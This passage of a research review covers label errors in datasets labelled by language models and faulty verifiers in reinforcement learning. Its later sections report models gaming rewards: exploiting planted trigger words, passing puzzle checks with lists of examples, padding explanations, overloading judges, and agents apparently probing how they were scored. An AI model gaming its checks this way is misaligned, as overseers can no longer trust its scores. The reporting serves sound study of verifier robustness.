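Much of the fingerprint is superficial. The software that extracted the text for one of the three datasets left frequent blank lines between sentences. When the classifier had to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, removing the formatting lowered its accuracy from 87% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%. The remaining differences are in vocabulary and subject matter, where a bias against a dialect or a group would appear. Mansour and Heckel did not test for such biases, and the datasets differ in more than their filters, so their result shows only that preferences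 of this general kind can survive training.

### The argument that large models need no filter

Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, models do best without any quality filter. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2%. Small models did better on filtered text. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the whole sample overtook all the others, but only after many passes through the data.

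Deliberately adding junk to the training data also did the larger models little harm when the junk was strings of random letters, and eventually improved them when it was pages with the words in random order. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris". Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn to treat junk as a separate kind of text, while a small one does not.

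They estimate that an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens would become better training data than a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations of training compute. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and a very long extrapolation from experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens. They still expect filtering to help developers with less computing power.

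They make an exception for false content, and their voting model shows when a filter would help with it. Let p be the share of relevant text that supports the right answer, and let c and w be the shares of correct and wrong text that the filter keeps. After filtering, the share supporting the right answer is

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

Filtering raises the share of correct text only if the filter keeps a larger fraction of the correct text than of the wrong text. If 90% of the text is correct and the filter keeps half of the correct text and a quarter of the wrong text, the share rises to 95%. If it keeps 5% of the correct text and 10% of the wrong text, the share falls to 82%. A very strict quality filter could lower the share in this way on a subject whose best pages look unpolished.

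The main finding is little evidence for or against filtering for safety. Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict general and educational text and answer easy questions, but did not test for hazardous knowledge. An accurate page on how to make a toxin would count as correct text in their formula, but a safety filter removes such a page because the model would learn from it.

Their results bear on how much a safety filter's errors matter. If large models can learn from almost any text, a developer with enough computing power loses useful training data when a broad blocklist removes millions of harmless pages. False negatives may also do more damage, because a model that can learn from shuffled words could learn from a garbled or fragmentary page that a filter missed.

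## Datasets labelled by language models and what fine-tuned models inherit

A pretraining filter's label only determines whether a model sees a document, but in fine-tuning the model often learns to produce the labels themselves, so it can learn the labeller's mistakes directly. Many fine-tuning labels now come from language models, because prompting one costs far less than paying experts.

### How often the labels are wrong

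Datasets labelled by people contain errors too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Researchers had used these labels as gold labels for years. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at least 6% of the labels were estimated to be wrong.

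Language models often make several times as many errors. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had open models with seven billion parameters label five datasets whose correct labels were already known. For comparison, they trained a conventional classifier on a small set of correct labels and had it label the same items.

| Collection | Categories | Errors by language model | Errors by small classifier |
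|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (AGNews) | 4 | 19.0% | 12.3% |
| Questions from Yahoo! Answers | 10 | 40.0% | 47.1% |
| Pictures of clothing | 10 | 30.1% | 12.0% |
| Medical scans | 11 | 76.2% | 17.9% |
| Aerial photographs | 45 | 35.9% | 14.7% |

The small classifier did better on four of the five, so a few correct labels can be more useful than a general-purpose model's broad knowledge.

Newer models also make many errors on some tasks. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini sort research papers and Wikipedia articles by subject. It mislabelled 14% of the items in the easiest collection and 35% in the hardest. Some of these errors may be disagreements about where a borderline paper belongs.

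The accuracy of labels depends on the prompt as well as the model. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) studied named entity recognition, in which a labeller marks every mention of a person, place, organisation or other named thing in a text, in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*. On one collection of news text, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an F1 score of 75.1 out of 100 with a basic prompt and 85.0 with a more detailed one. On the same collection, the older GPT-3.5 had scored 55.4, crowd workers 63.3 and experts 94.3.

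Changing the prompt also changed the kind of mistake gpt-oss-120b made. With the basic prompt, 43% of its errors were entities that did not exist. With an automatically refined prompt, half of its errors were real entities with the wrong type, such as a company marked as a place. Models fine-tuned on datasets labelled by the same model can therefore learn different mistakes if the labelling prompts differed.

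The choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions, whether or not the researcher intends it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social-science studies with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The statistical conclusion differed from the one that human labels supported for about one hypothesis in three with the best models, and about half with small models. Wrong labels can bias a regression in any direction, so a researcher who tries a few models and prompts can often find a combination that gives the desired result. A researcher who tries only one combination can still reach a wrong conclusion by accident. The risk was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where a few changed labels can change the result.

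### Correct labels that developers misread

Even a correct label does harm if a developer misreads it. Preference data, which developers use to train chatbots, consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The label is only a comparison, so both answers may be good or both may be bad.

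*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to classify each answer in two popular preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, as safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous, hateful, sexual and harassing content. The model labelled 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe.

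Neither figure is an error rate, because both datasets' labels compare two answers. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" marks the safer answer, which can still be mildly harmful if the other is very harmful. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" marks the less helpful answer, which may be safe. These percentages and the share of pairs that Kumar and colleagues kept after cleaning together give the full breakdown.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
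|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted, but by their own checker's classifications this is true of about 0.3% of the pairs. The usual problem is in the third row, where both answers are harmful. A developer who takes "chosen" to mean "safe" would use these pairs to train the model to give the milder of two harmful answers when it should refuse. In HH-RLHF, most pairs are irrelevant to safety, and in a few the less safe answer is labelled as preferred. For example, when a user asked for a senator's home address, the preferred answer offered to help and the rejected one refused.

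The checker, GPT-4o-mini, can also be wrong. It agreed with human annotators on 93.0% of 200 answers, but these came from the models that Kumar and colleagues trained, not from the two datasets. If its accuracy on the datasets was similar, its errors could not explain figures as high as 82.2% and 87.2%. They could easily explain the 0.3% and 1.8% in the last row, so the true number of inverted pairs is uncertain.

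The figures also depend on how strict the policy is. In one example, a user wants to hide a licence plate to steal petrol, and the chosen answer is a muddled remark about putting the plate in the boot of the car. Kumar and colleagues count this answer as helping with a crime, but another reader might call it useless rather than unsafe.

Filtering kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, leaving 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%). All training used cleaned data, so the results do not measure how much harm the original pairs would have done.

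### What the trained model inherits

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared three ways of finding named entities in the same test texts. They prompted a large language model directly, fine-tuned a smaller model on texts the large one labelled, and fine-tuned the same smaller model on correct labels. The table shows F1 scores, using the best available set of machine labels for each collection.

| Collection | Large model, prompted | Small model, machine labels | Small model, correct labels |
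|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| News text (NoiseBench) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikipedia text | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The small model scored within about three points of its labeller. When trained on correct labels, it scored 9 to 17 points higher, so the machine labels, rather than the model's size, were limiting its score.

Merdjanovska and colleagues then checked whether the two models made errors in the same places. Of the entities that the small model missed in the test texts, 78.9% were in places where the large model had also made an error. The overlap was 81.1% for entities with partly wrong boundaries, 63.4% for invented entities and 55.1% for wrong types. They conclude that fine-tuning largely passes on omissions and boundary errors, while the trained model makes more of its type errors independently.

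These percentages probably overstate inheritance. An obscure name in an ambiguous sentence is difficult for any model, so a small model trained on correct labels would also miss some of the entities that the large model missed. The comparison did not include such a model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 78.9% comes from the labels rather than the difficulty of the text. The gap between the last two columns of the table is better evidence, because only the labels changed between them.

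A trained model can also do better than its labeller if it has information that the labeller lacked. Thapaliya and colleagues used labels from GPT-5.4-mini to train networks that use the citations or links between documents as well as their text. In Cora, a collection of research papers, 66.6% of the labels were correct, but the networks classified about 76% of the papers correctly. In PubMed, a collection of medical papers, the networks were less accurate than the labels, at 80–82% compared with 86.1%. These comparisons are loose because the language model labelled a small selection of typical papers, while the networks classified every paper.

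### Why random flips understate the damage

Most experiments on wrong labels start with correct ones and change some of them at random. Li and Sen (2026) did this in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* with three older language models, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 2 with seven billion. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples, then fine-tuned the models on film and business reviews, questions about a passage, and translation. For the reviews, they corrupted labels by swapping "positive" and "negative".

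| Model | Correct labels | 20% swapped | 30% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 20% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by less than four points. This fits the theory that random errors partly cancel out as long as most labels are right. At 40%, only a slim majority of labels were right, and Qwen2 did little better than guessing. On the question-answering task, though, Llama 2 scored worse with 30% of the answers corrupted than with 40%, so small differences between individual results mean little.

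Typing and grammar mistakes in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point. Li and Sen's conclusion that label errors do the most damage is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. A model trained on a swapped label is given the opposite of the correct answer, while a review with a few misspelt words still has the right label. Their result better supports the view that developers should check a dataset's labels before they correct its spelling.

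Where wrong labels end up matters, as well as how many there are. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned an encoder model that answers set questions about a message, such as which department should handle a support request. A language model had written and labelled all 2,818 training examples. Trained on all of them, the encoder answered 86.9% of the test questions correctly, up from 69.4% before fine-tuning. It answered 84.8% correctly when trained on half of the examples, and 74.3% when trained on 143.

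Khan and Misri then corrupted the labels in two ways. In the first, each wrong label was a random choice among the other options. In the second, it was always the wrong option that models trained on the original labels were most likely to choose, so a login problem, for example, became a password problem.

| Corrupted labels | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, random | −3.4 points |
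| 40%, random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, most tempting option | −7.4 points |

The same number of errors did more than twice as much damage when they all pointed to the option the model was already most likely to confuse with the right answer, rather than to random options. Suppose a question has twelve options and 20% of its labels are wrong. If the errors are random, messages about login problems get the right label 80% of the time and each wrong label about 1.8% of the time. If every error goes to "password", the option most easily confused with the right one, that label appears 20% of the time.

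They also estimated how many correctly labelled examples would give the same accuracy as each corrupted set. The estimate was about 1,100 for the full set with 20% random errors and about 455 for the full set with tempting errors. Each corrupted set still contained 2,270 correct labels, so the wrong labels cancelled much of the benefit of the correct ones.

The exact figures are uncertain because each corrupted set was used for only one training run. The 95% interval for 10% random errors runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. A more basic limitation is that the same language model labelled both the training and the test examples. If it consistently misunderstood a category, an encoder that learned the same misunderstanding would be scored as correct.

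A second language model, from a different family, disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. Khan and Misri estimate that training errors at this rate would lower the score by 0.1 points if the wrong labels were random and by 1.3 points if they were the tempting option. The disagreements were somewhat closer to the second kind. Of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, the tempting option was chosen in between 11 and 18, depending on how it was identified, compared with about nine expected from random choice. But the comparison would miss any mistake that both language models made.

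Wrong labels also distorted the encoder's confidence. Its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy after training on the original labels, but 12.3 points below its accuracy after training with 20% random errors. Part of this shift may have arisen because the training software also used corrupted examples to adjust the confidence scores. Whatever the cause, a developer who kept the old threshold for sending uncertain messages to a person would send many more.

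The errors of real labellers are also concentrated in particular subjects. Thapaliya and colleagues divided collections of documents into clusters with similar content and measured a language model's accuracy in each. In a collection of computer-science papers, GPT-3.5-turbo correctly labelled 64.7% of the papers whose true field was databases, but its accuracy on those papers was 81.0% in one cluster and 21.6% in another.

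As a check, they ran the same analysis on artificial labels whose errors depended only on the true category and found no such differences between clusters. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, but Thapaliya and colleagues report that the errors of the newer GPT-5.4-mini were still uneven in two of the five collections they tested.

The cluster with 21.6% accuracy is a real instance of Angluin and Laird's counterexample, in which labels are mostly right overall but mostly wrong for one kind of item. The collection has four fields, so the three wrong ones share the other 78.4% of the cluster's labels, and at least one of them must be more common there than the right one. A model that fits these labels will learn a wrong answer for the whole cluster. Random label swaps at the same overall rate would leave the right field in the majority everywhere.

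Li and Sen cite a similar finding by Zhu and colleagues (2022), in which the encoder BERT performed well with artificial label errors but substantially worse with realistic ones. The entity-recognition results also fit this pattern. On news text, machine labels with an F1 of 85.0 lowered the small model's score by about ten points, while swapping 20% of the review labels lowered scores by at most four. The tasks and measures differ, so this is only a rough comparison. But a developer who has tested a training method with random swaps should expect it to do worse on labels from a language model.

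### What cleaning recovers

To test how well a model could do if every wrong label were found, Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the machine labels with the correct ones and left the wrong labels out of the training loss. The trained model did almost as well as one trained on correct labels. In practice, developers don't have the correct labels, so cleaning methods have to guess which machine labels are wrong.

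The best-known approach is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced. It uses a classifier's own predictions to find suspicious labels:

1. Split the data into parts, and score each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no item's own label influences its score.
2. For each category, take all the items that carry its label and average their scores for that category. This average becomes the category's threshold.
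3. Flag any item whose score for a different category reaches that category's threshold.

If comments labelled "toxic" have an average toxicity score of 0.8, a comment labelled "harmless" with a score of 0.85 would be flagged, but one with a score of 0.6 would not. Using a separate average for each category accounts for a classifier that generally gives higher scores for some categories than for others.

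Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used this method to flag possible errors in their ten test sets, then asked people to check the flagged items. On average, 51% of the flags were right. This helps reviewers a great deal, because they would find only about three errors in a hundred items picked at random. But the flags are not accurate enough for automatic deletion, because about half of the deleted labels would have been correct.

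The method works less well when errors are concentrated in one subject. In the cluster of database papers with 21.6% accuracy, a classifier trained on the other papers would learn to predict the most common wrong field. Its predictions would match the wrong labels, and it might flag the correct ones.

Several newer methods replace suspicious labels automatically. Nguyen and colleagues compared four of them on the collections that their language models had labelled. Docta gives an item the label that most similar items have. SELC relies on predictions from early in training, before a network starts to memorise wrong labels. SiDyP takes candidate labels from similar items and refines them with a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise. CANOLA is their own method. It estimates how often each category is mistaken for each other one, trains a network that allows for those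 mistakes, and then moves the labels gradually towards the network's predictions:

new label = α × prediction + (1 − α) × old label

For example, take a comment labelled "harmless", which counts as a toxicity of 0, and a network that predicts 0.7. With α at 0.5, the label moves to 0.35 after one round and to 0.525 after two. It becomes "toxic" only after the second round, so one unusual prediction is not enough to change the category.

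The table shows the share of wrong labels before and after each method.

| Collection | Before | Docta | SELC | SiDyP | CANOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 19.0% | 22.1% | 19.0% | 29.9% | 16.3% |
| Questions | 40.0% | 48.4% | 40.4% | 41.2% | 35.9% |
| Clothing | 30.1% | 26.4% | 26.5% | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| Medical scans | 76.2% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| Aerial photographs | 35.9% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 29.7% | 21.2% |

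On the two text collections, none of the three older methods reduced the errors, and some added many. CANOLA lowered the error rate in every case, but on average only from about 40% to 32%.

Language-model errors also seem harder to clean than some others. Nguyen and colleagues labelled the same news articles with automatically written rules, which got 44.1% of them wrong. CANOLA reduced this error rate to 16.4%, and reduced the language model's from 19.0% to almost the same level. The language model's errors were probably harder to clean because those that remained were consistent enough to look like a real pattern, although the experiment did not test this.

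Correcting labels does not always improve the model trained on them. For the medical scans, another labelling method, which copied labels from similar images, had an error rate of 27.6%. CANOLA lowered it to 21.5%, but the F1 score of a classifier trained on the corrected labels fell from 80.4 to 75.1. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it matters which labels a method corrects, because some examples are more useful for training than others. For the aerial photographs, by contrast, cleaning the language model's labels raised the classifier's score from 62.5 to 77.2.

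Thapaliya and colleagues' method for correcting a language model's labels estimates how reliable the model is in each cluster of documents by checking whether similar and linked documents have the same label. It requires more evidence to change a label in a cluster where it rates the model as reliable. Of the 4,787 changes it made, 56.8% replaced a wrong label with the right one, 23.0% replaced a right label with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong label with another. The net gain was 1,617 correct labels. But if the model makes the same mistake across a whole group of similar documents, their labels match, and the method wrongly rates the model as reliable there.

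Training can also skip labels that look wrong, leaving the labels themselves unchanged. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared each label with the model's current prediction and used the model's confidence to decide which disagreements to skip. Applying a single rule to all disagreements often made results worse. With the larger of their two models, it lowered the average F1 on OntoNotes from 62.5 to 52.5, because most words are not part of any entity and the rule skipped too many useful labels. A rule that skipped only suspected omissions worked better. The best rule for each collection gave an average gain of 0.8 to 2.0 points, compared with the 9 to 17 points that correct labels would have added.

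Choosing the right rule requires knowing which kind of error is most common, and finding that out takes some correct labels. A developer who has correct labels may do better to train on them. Merdjanovska and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that a small set of correct labels helps more when used for training than when used to choose between models trained on noisy labels.

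## Reinforcement learning experiments with wrong rewards

Fine-tuning uses a fixed set of labeled examples, while in reinforcement learning a verifier labels text the model has just written. The verifier's error rates can therefore change as the model changes.

### How training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts

GRPO, the training method described earlier, scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

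Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, three of them correct, and the verifier accepts those three and one wrong answer. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the four accepted answers score +1 and the others −1. Training therefore reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones. If the verifier accepted all eight, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

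*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about such training. If the developer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, the ideal final model multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor. For example, if a model initially gives the right answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts only those two answers, their probabilities approach 80% and 20% as the penalty approaches zero. The wrong answer becomes four times as common, but it still makes up one in five of the accepted answers.

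Real training takes many small steps and departs from this ideal. When two answers to the same question are both accepted, training more often reinforces the one the model already produces more often, which makes that answer still more common relative to the other. An accepted wrong answer that starts out more common than the right one will therefore tend to increase its lead.

### How often verifiers are wrong

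Verifiers that compare a final answer with a stored one mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of both on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

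J is the share of the training signal that remains after random errors, before any scaling by the standard deviation. The difference between the two verifiers is largest on hard questions. If 20% of a model's answers are correct, all of the rule checker's rewards go to correct answers, but only 38% of the language model verifier's rewards do.

Rule checkers reject correct answers mainly because of notation and formatting, and how many they reject depends heavily on their settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the stored ones. In an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct.

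Software tests more often accept wrong programs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests. But when language models wrote the tests for repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct patch. One reward model for mathematics also rejected 39.2% of correct answers, while accepting only 2.0% of wrong ones.

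Nearly all of these rates come from fixed collections of answers, and they may not hold as a model improves. In a test outside training, a judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) rose from 32% to 83% as stronger models wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had measured such a change directly during reinforcement learning.

### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. Each time a question came up, they chose at random whether to corrupt its reliable test results by swapping pass and fail for all the answers. When they swapped 15% of these groups of answers, the model's best success rate on the first try was 81.6%, compared with 81.4% for clean training. Average test scores late in training stayed within one percentage point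 of the clean run's at the tested rates up to 20%. They were about two points lower at 30% and clearly lower at 40%.

These results are less precise than they look. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and every score comes from the same 90 problems.

Swapping a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It reverses the training effect of every answer in the group, so if a fifth of groups are reversed, 60% of the signal remains on average. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping individual answers or test results did more damage. At a rate of 10%, these flips lowered the best scores of two models by 3 to 5 points, compared with at most one point for whole-group swaps, although most of these comparisons are based on one or two runs.

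The scaling within each group probably explains the difference. If all eight answers to an easy question are correct, swapping the rewards of the whole group leaves them equal, so the group has no effect on training. Flipping only one reward gives that answer a score of −2.6 and each of the others +0.4. These errors fall on random answers, so their effects should eventually cancel out, but they make a short training run noisier.

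Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme result from Lv and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions. J is only 0.2 at that rate, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% after clean training. At 50%, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

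Part of this difference may come from the models' earlier training. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. When researchers gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. This suggests the test was in the Qwen model's training data. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, but a high score for a Qwen model on this benchmark is poor evidence that noisy rewards do no harm.

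Rad and colleagues compared several pairs of random error rates on programming tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for the same number of steps in every condition. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
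| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

False positives did more harm, although the two verifiers with a J of 0.3 should have been equally good if J alone mattered. Rad and colleagues connect this to their finding that errors disappear faster late in training when there are no false negatives. But that finding supports the opposite result, because it favours the verifier that makes only false positives.

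Their formula for the gap between correct and wrong answers, J/σ, offers a better explanation. When 12.8% of answers are correct, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, all of them correct. The verifier with only false positives accepts about 74%, of which only 17% are correct. The standard deviation σ is larger in the second case, so the same J produces a smaller gap. For groups of eight answers, the calculated gap is about a quarter larger with false negatives than with false positives.

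The calculation reverses when more than half of the answers are correct, and false negatives do more harm than false positives. This may explain an apparently contrary result that Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) cite in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Mitsuhashi and colleagues injected random errors of both kinds into training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and found false negatives more damaging. GSM8K is easy enough that their model may have been right most of the time.

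### False positives that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an otherwise perfect verifier that they deliberately made accept any answer containing a chosen word. The models started at about 20% accuracy. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

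The two words led to different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model began its answer with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly. It stopped improving once nearly every answer earned the reward. With "python", it wrote something like a Python program, which it could not run, and then gave an arbitrary number as the result. Training rewarded this habit until the model lost what arithmetic ability it had.

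Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average score that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. If 20% of all answers are correct but only 5% of those that mention Python are, the standard deviation across all answers is 0.4 and the conditional advantage is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.375. They then repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers and found this pattern.

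| Trigger at the start of training | Answers with it are better than average | Answers with it are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy stops improving too early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger spreads along with correct answers, and accuracy stops improving too early | The trigger becomes rarer, with little effect |

A verifier's initial error rate does not show either of these properties. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true sum. Within about 50 steps it was accepting almost everything, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that wrong answers passed only if they fell on one particular side of the true sum. This verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the final models were worse, probably because training now pushed them towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

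Even extreme false negatives were less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese. Another learned to insert repetitive English words, which confused the program that identified the language. Both then learned arithmetic, though later than they would have otherwise.

Models also learn to exploit errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles that ask for a general rule to explain a set of labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right labels, so a plain list of the examples and their labels passed. From about step 250, the models' rewards rose above their true performance. One trained model used such lists on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

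Language-model judges have failed in the same way during training. With one judge, 94% of a model's outputs came to consist of the words "Thought Process:". With another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers within about 170 steps. When Meta's researchers trained an agent on Gaia2, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, it learned to overload its judge with complicated output. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that the agents involved in one security incident seemed to be acting mainly to learn how they were scored.

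In most of these cases, researchers could measure the true reward only with another imperfect test. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. They could compute exactly which features determined each decision. A perfect verifier rewarded explanations that cited all of those features and no others. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited all ten features always passed.

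Training with the faulty verifier raised the reward to 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the perfect verifier raised the true score to 0.871 on average. The model trained with the faulty verifier had learned to pad its lists of features, and in one late explanation it cited eight when three had decided the case. Its explanations did not become unusually long, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the problem.

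One verifier checked only whether the model had named the right decision. The model could already do that, so every answer soon earned the full reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A language-model judge did no measurable harm on this task.

Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict these outcomes before training. They wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that checked only the decision did so 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, and the one that rewarded padding did so 20.8% of the time. They also recorded whether each verifier gave too much credit or too little. In the original runs, verifiers that gave too much credit did 2.3 times as much damage as those that gave too little, for the same share of wrong preferences. Rewarding padding lowered the true score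 in all ten replication runs, but by very different amounts, so the audit predicts the type of failure better than its size.

### False positives that a model does not exploit

Repeated false positives do not always lead to collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the tests that come with MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained one group of models with these tests and another with about a hundred stricter tests per exercise, keeping everything else the same.

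The models trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained with the strict tests. On new exercises, where the stricter kind of test graded both groups, they scored 0.20 points lower, with a plausible range from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The extra reward therefore did not reflect greater ability, but the wrong rewards did little measurable harm.

Zhang inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main experiment that had failed the stricter tests, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests or ambiguities in the exercise. Counting every failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the count of mistakes.

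The share of rewards that went to programs failing the stricter tests did not grow during training. Zhang gives several reasons. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass the weak tests, they get the same reward, so nothing in that group favours the wrong one. The wrong programs also had little in common, and all 55 from the exercise that produced the most were different. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the characteristic mistake was at least as common before training as after it among programs that passed the weak tests, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes rather than taught new ones.

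This is only limited reassurance, because the models had just 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and training improved their scores on new MBPP exercises by only 2.3 to 2.9 points. The data cannot rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be at least a quarter of that gain. A stronger model, or one trained for much longer, might find a shortcut that these models never produced.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why the "python" trigger was so destructive and the weak tests were not. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, a setup small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They kept the false-positive rate fixed and varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

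At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem, this share fell to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, and accuracy reached only 84.0%. The share varied widely across these ten runs, ending at 56% in one and below 12.8% in five. With larger training steps, however, it rose sharply in all ten runs.

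The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an answer to one problem also makes that answer a little more likely on others. Training on problems where the answer is rejected makes it less likely again. This is enough to suppress a mistake that is rewarded on only one problem in 64, but nothing counteracts a mistake that is rewarded on every problem. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters.

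The planted word "python" earned a reward on every question, whereas the wrong programs that passed the weak MBPP tests were specific to each problem. Li and colleagues present their account only as a hypothesis about larger models, and the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Their account suggests that a developer should check whether the same wrong output passes on many questions.

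### Why some studies find noise harmless and others destructive

In their title, Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough, while Zhu and Kang (2026) titled their paper on the same kind of training *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi point out that the two studies tested different errors. Plesner and colleagues redrew their random errors each time a question came up, so a question that got a wrong reward once usually got a correct one the next time. Zhu and Kang replaced the stored answers to some questions with wrong answers the model had produced, so the verifier made the same mistake every time those questions came up.

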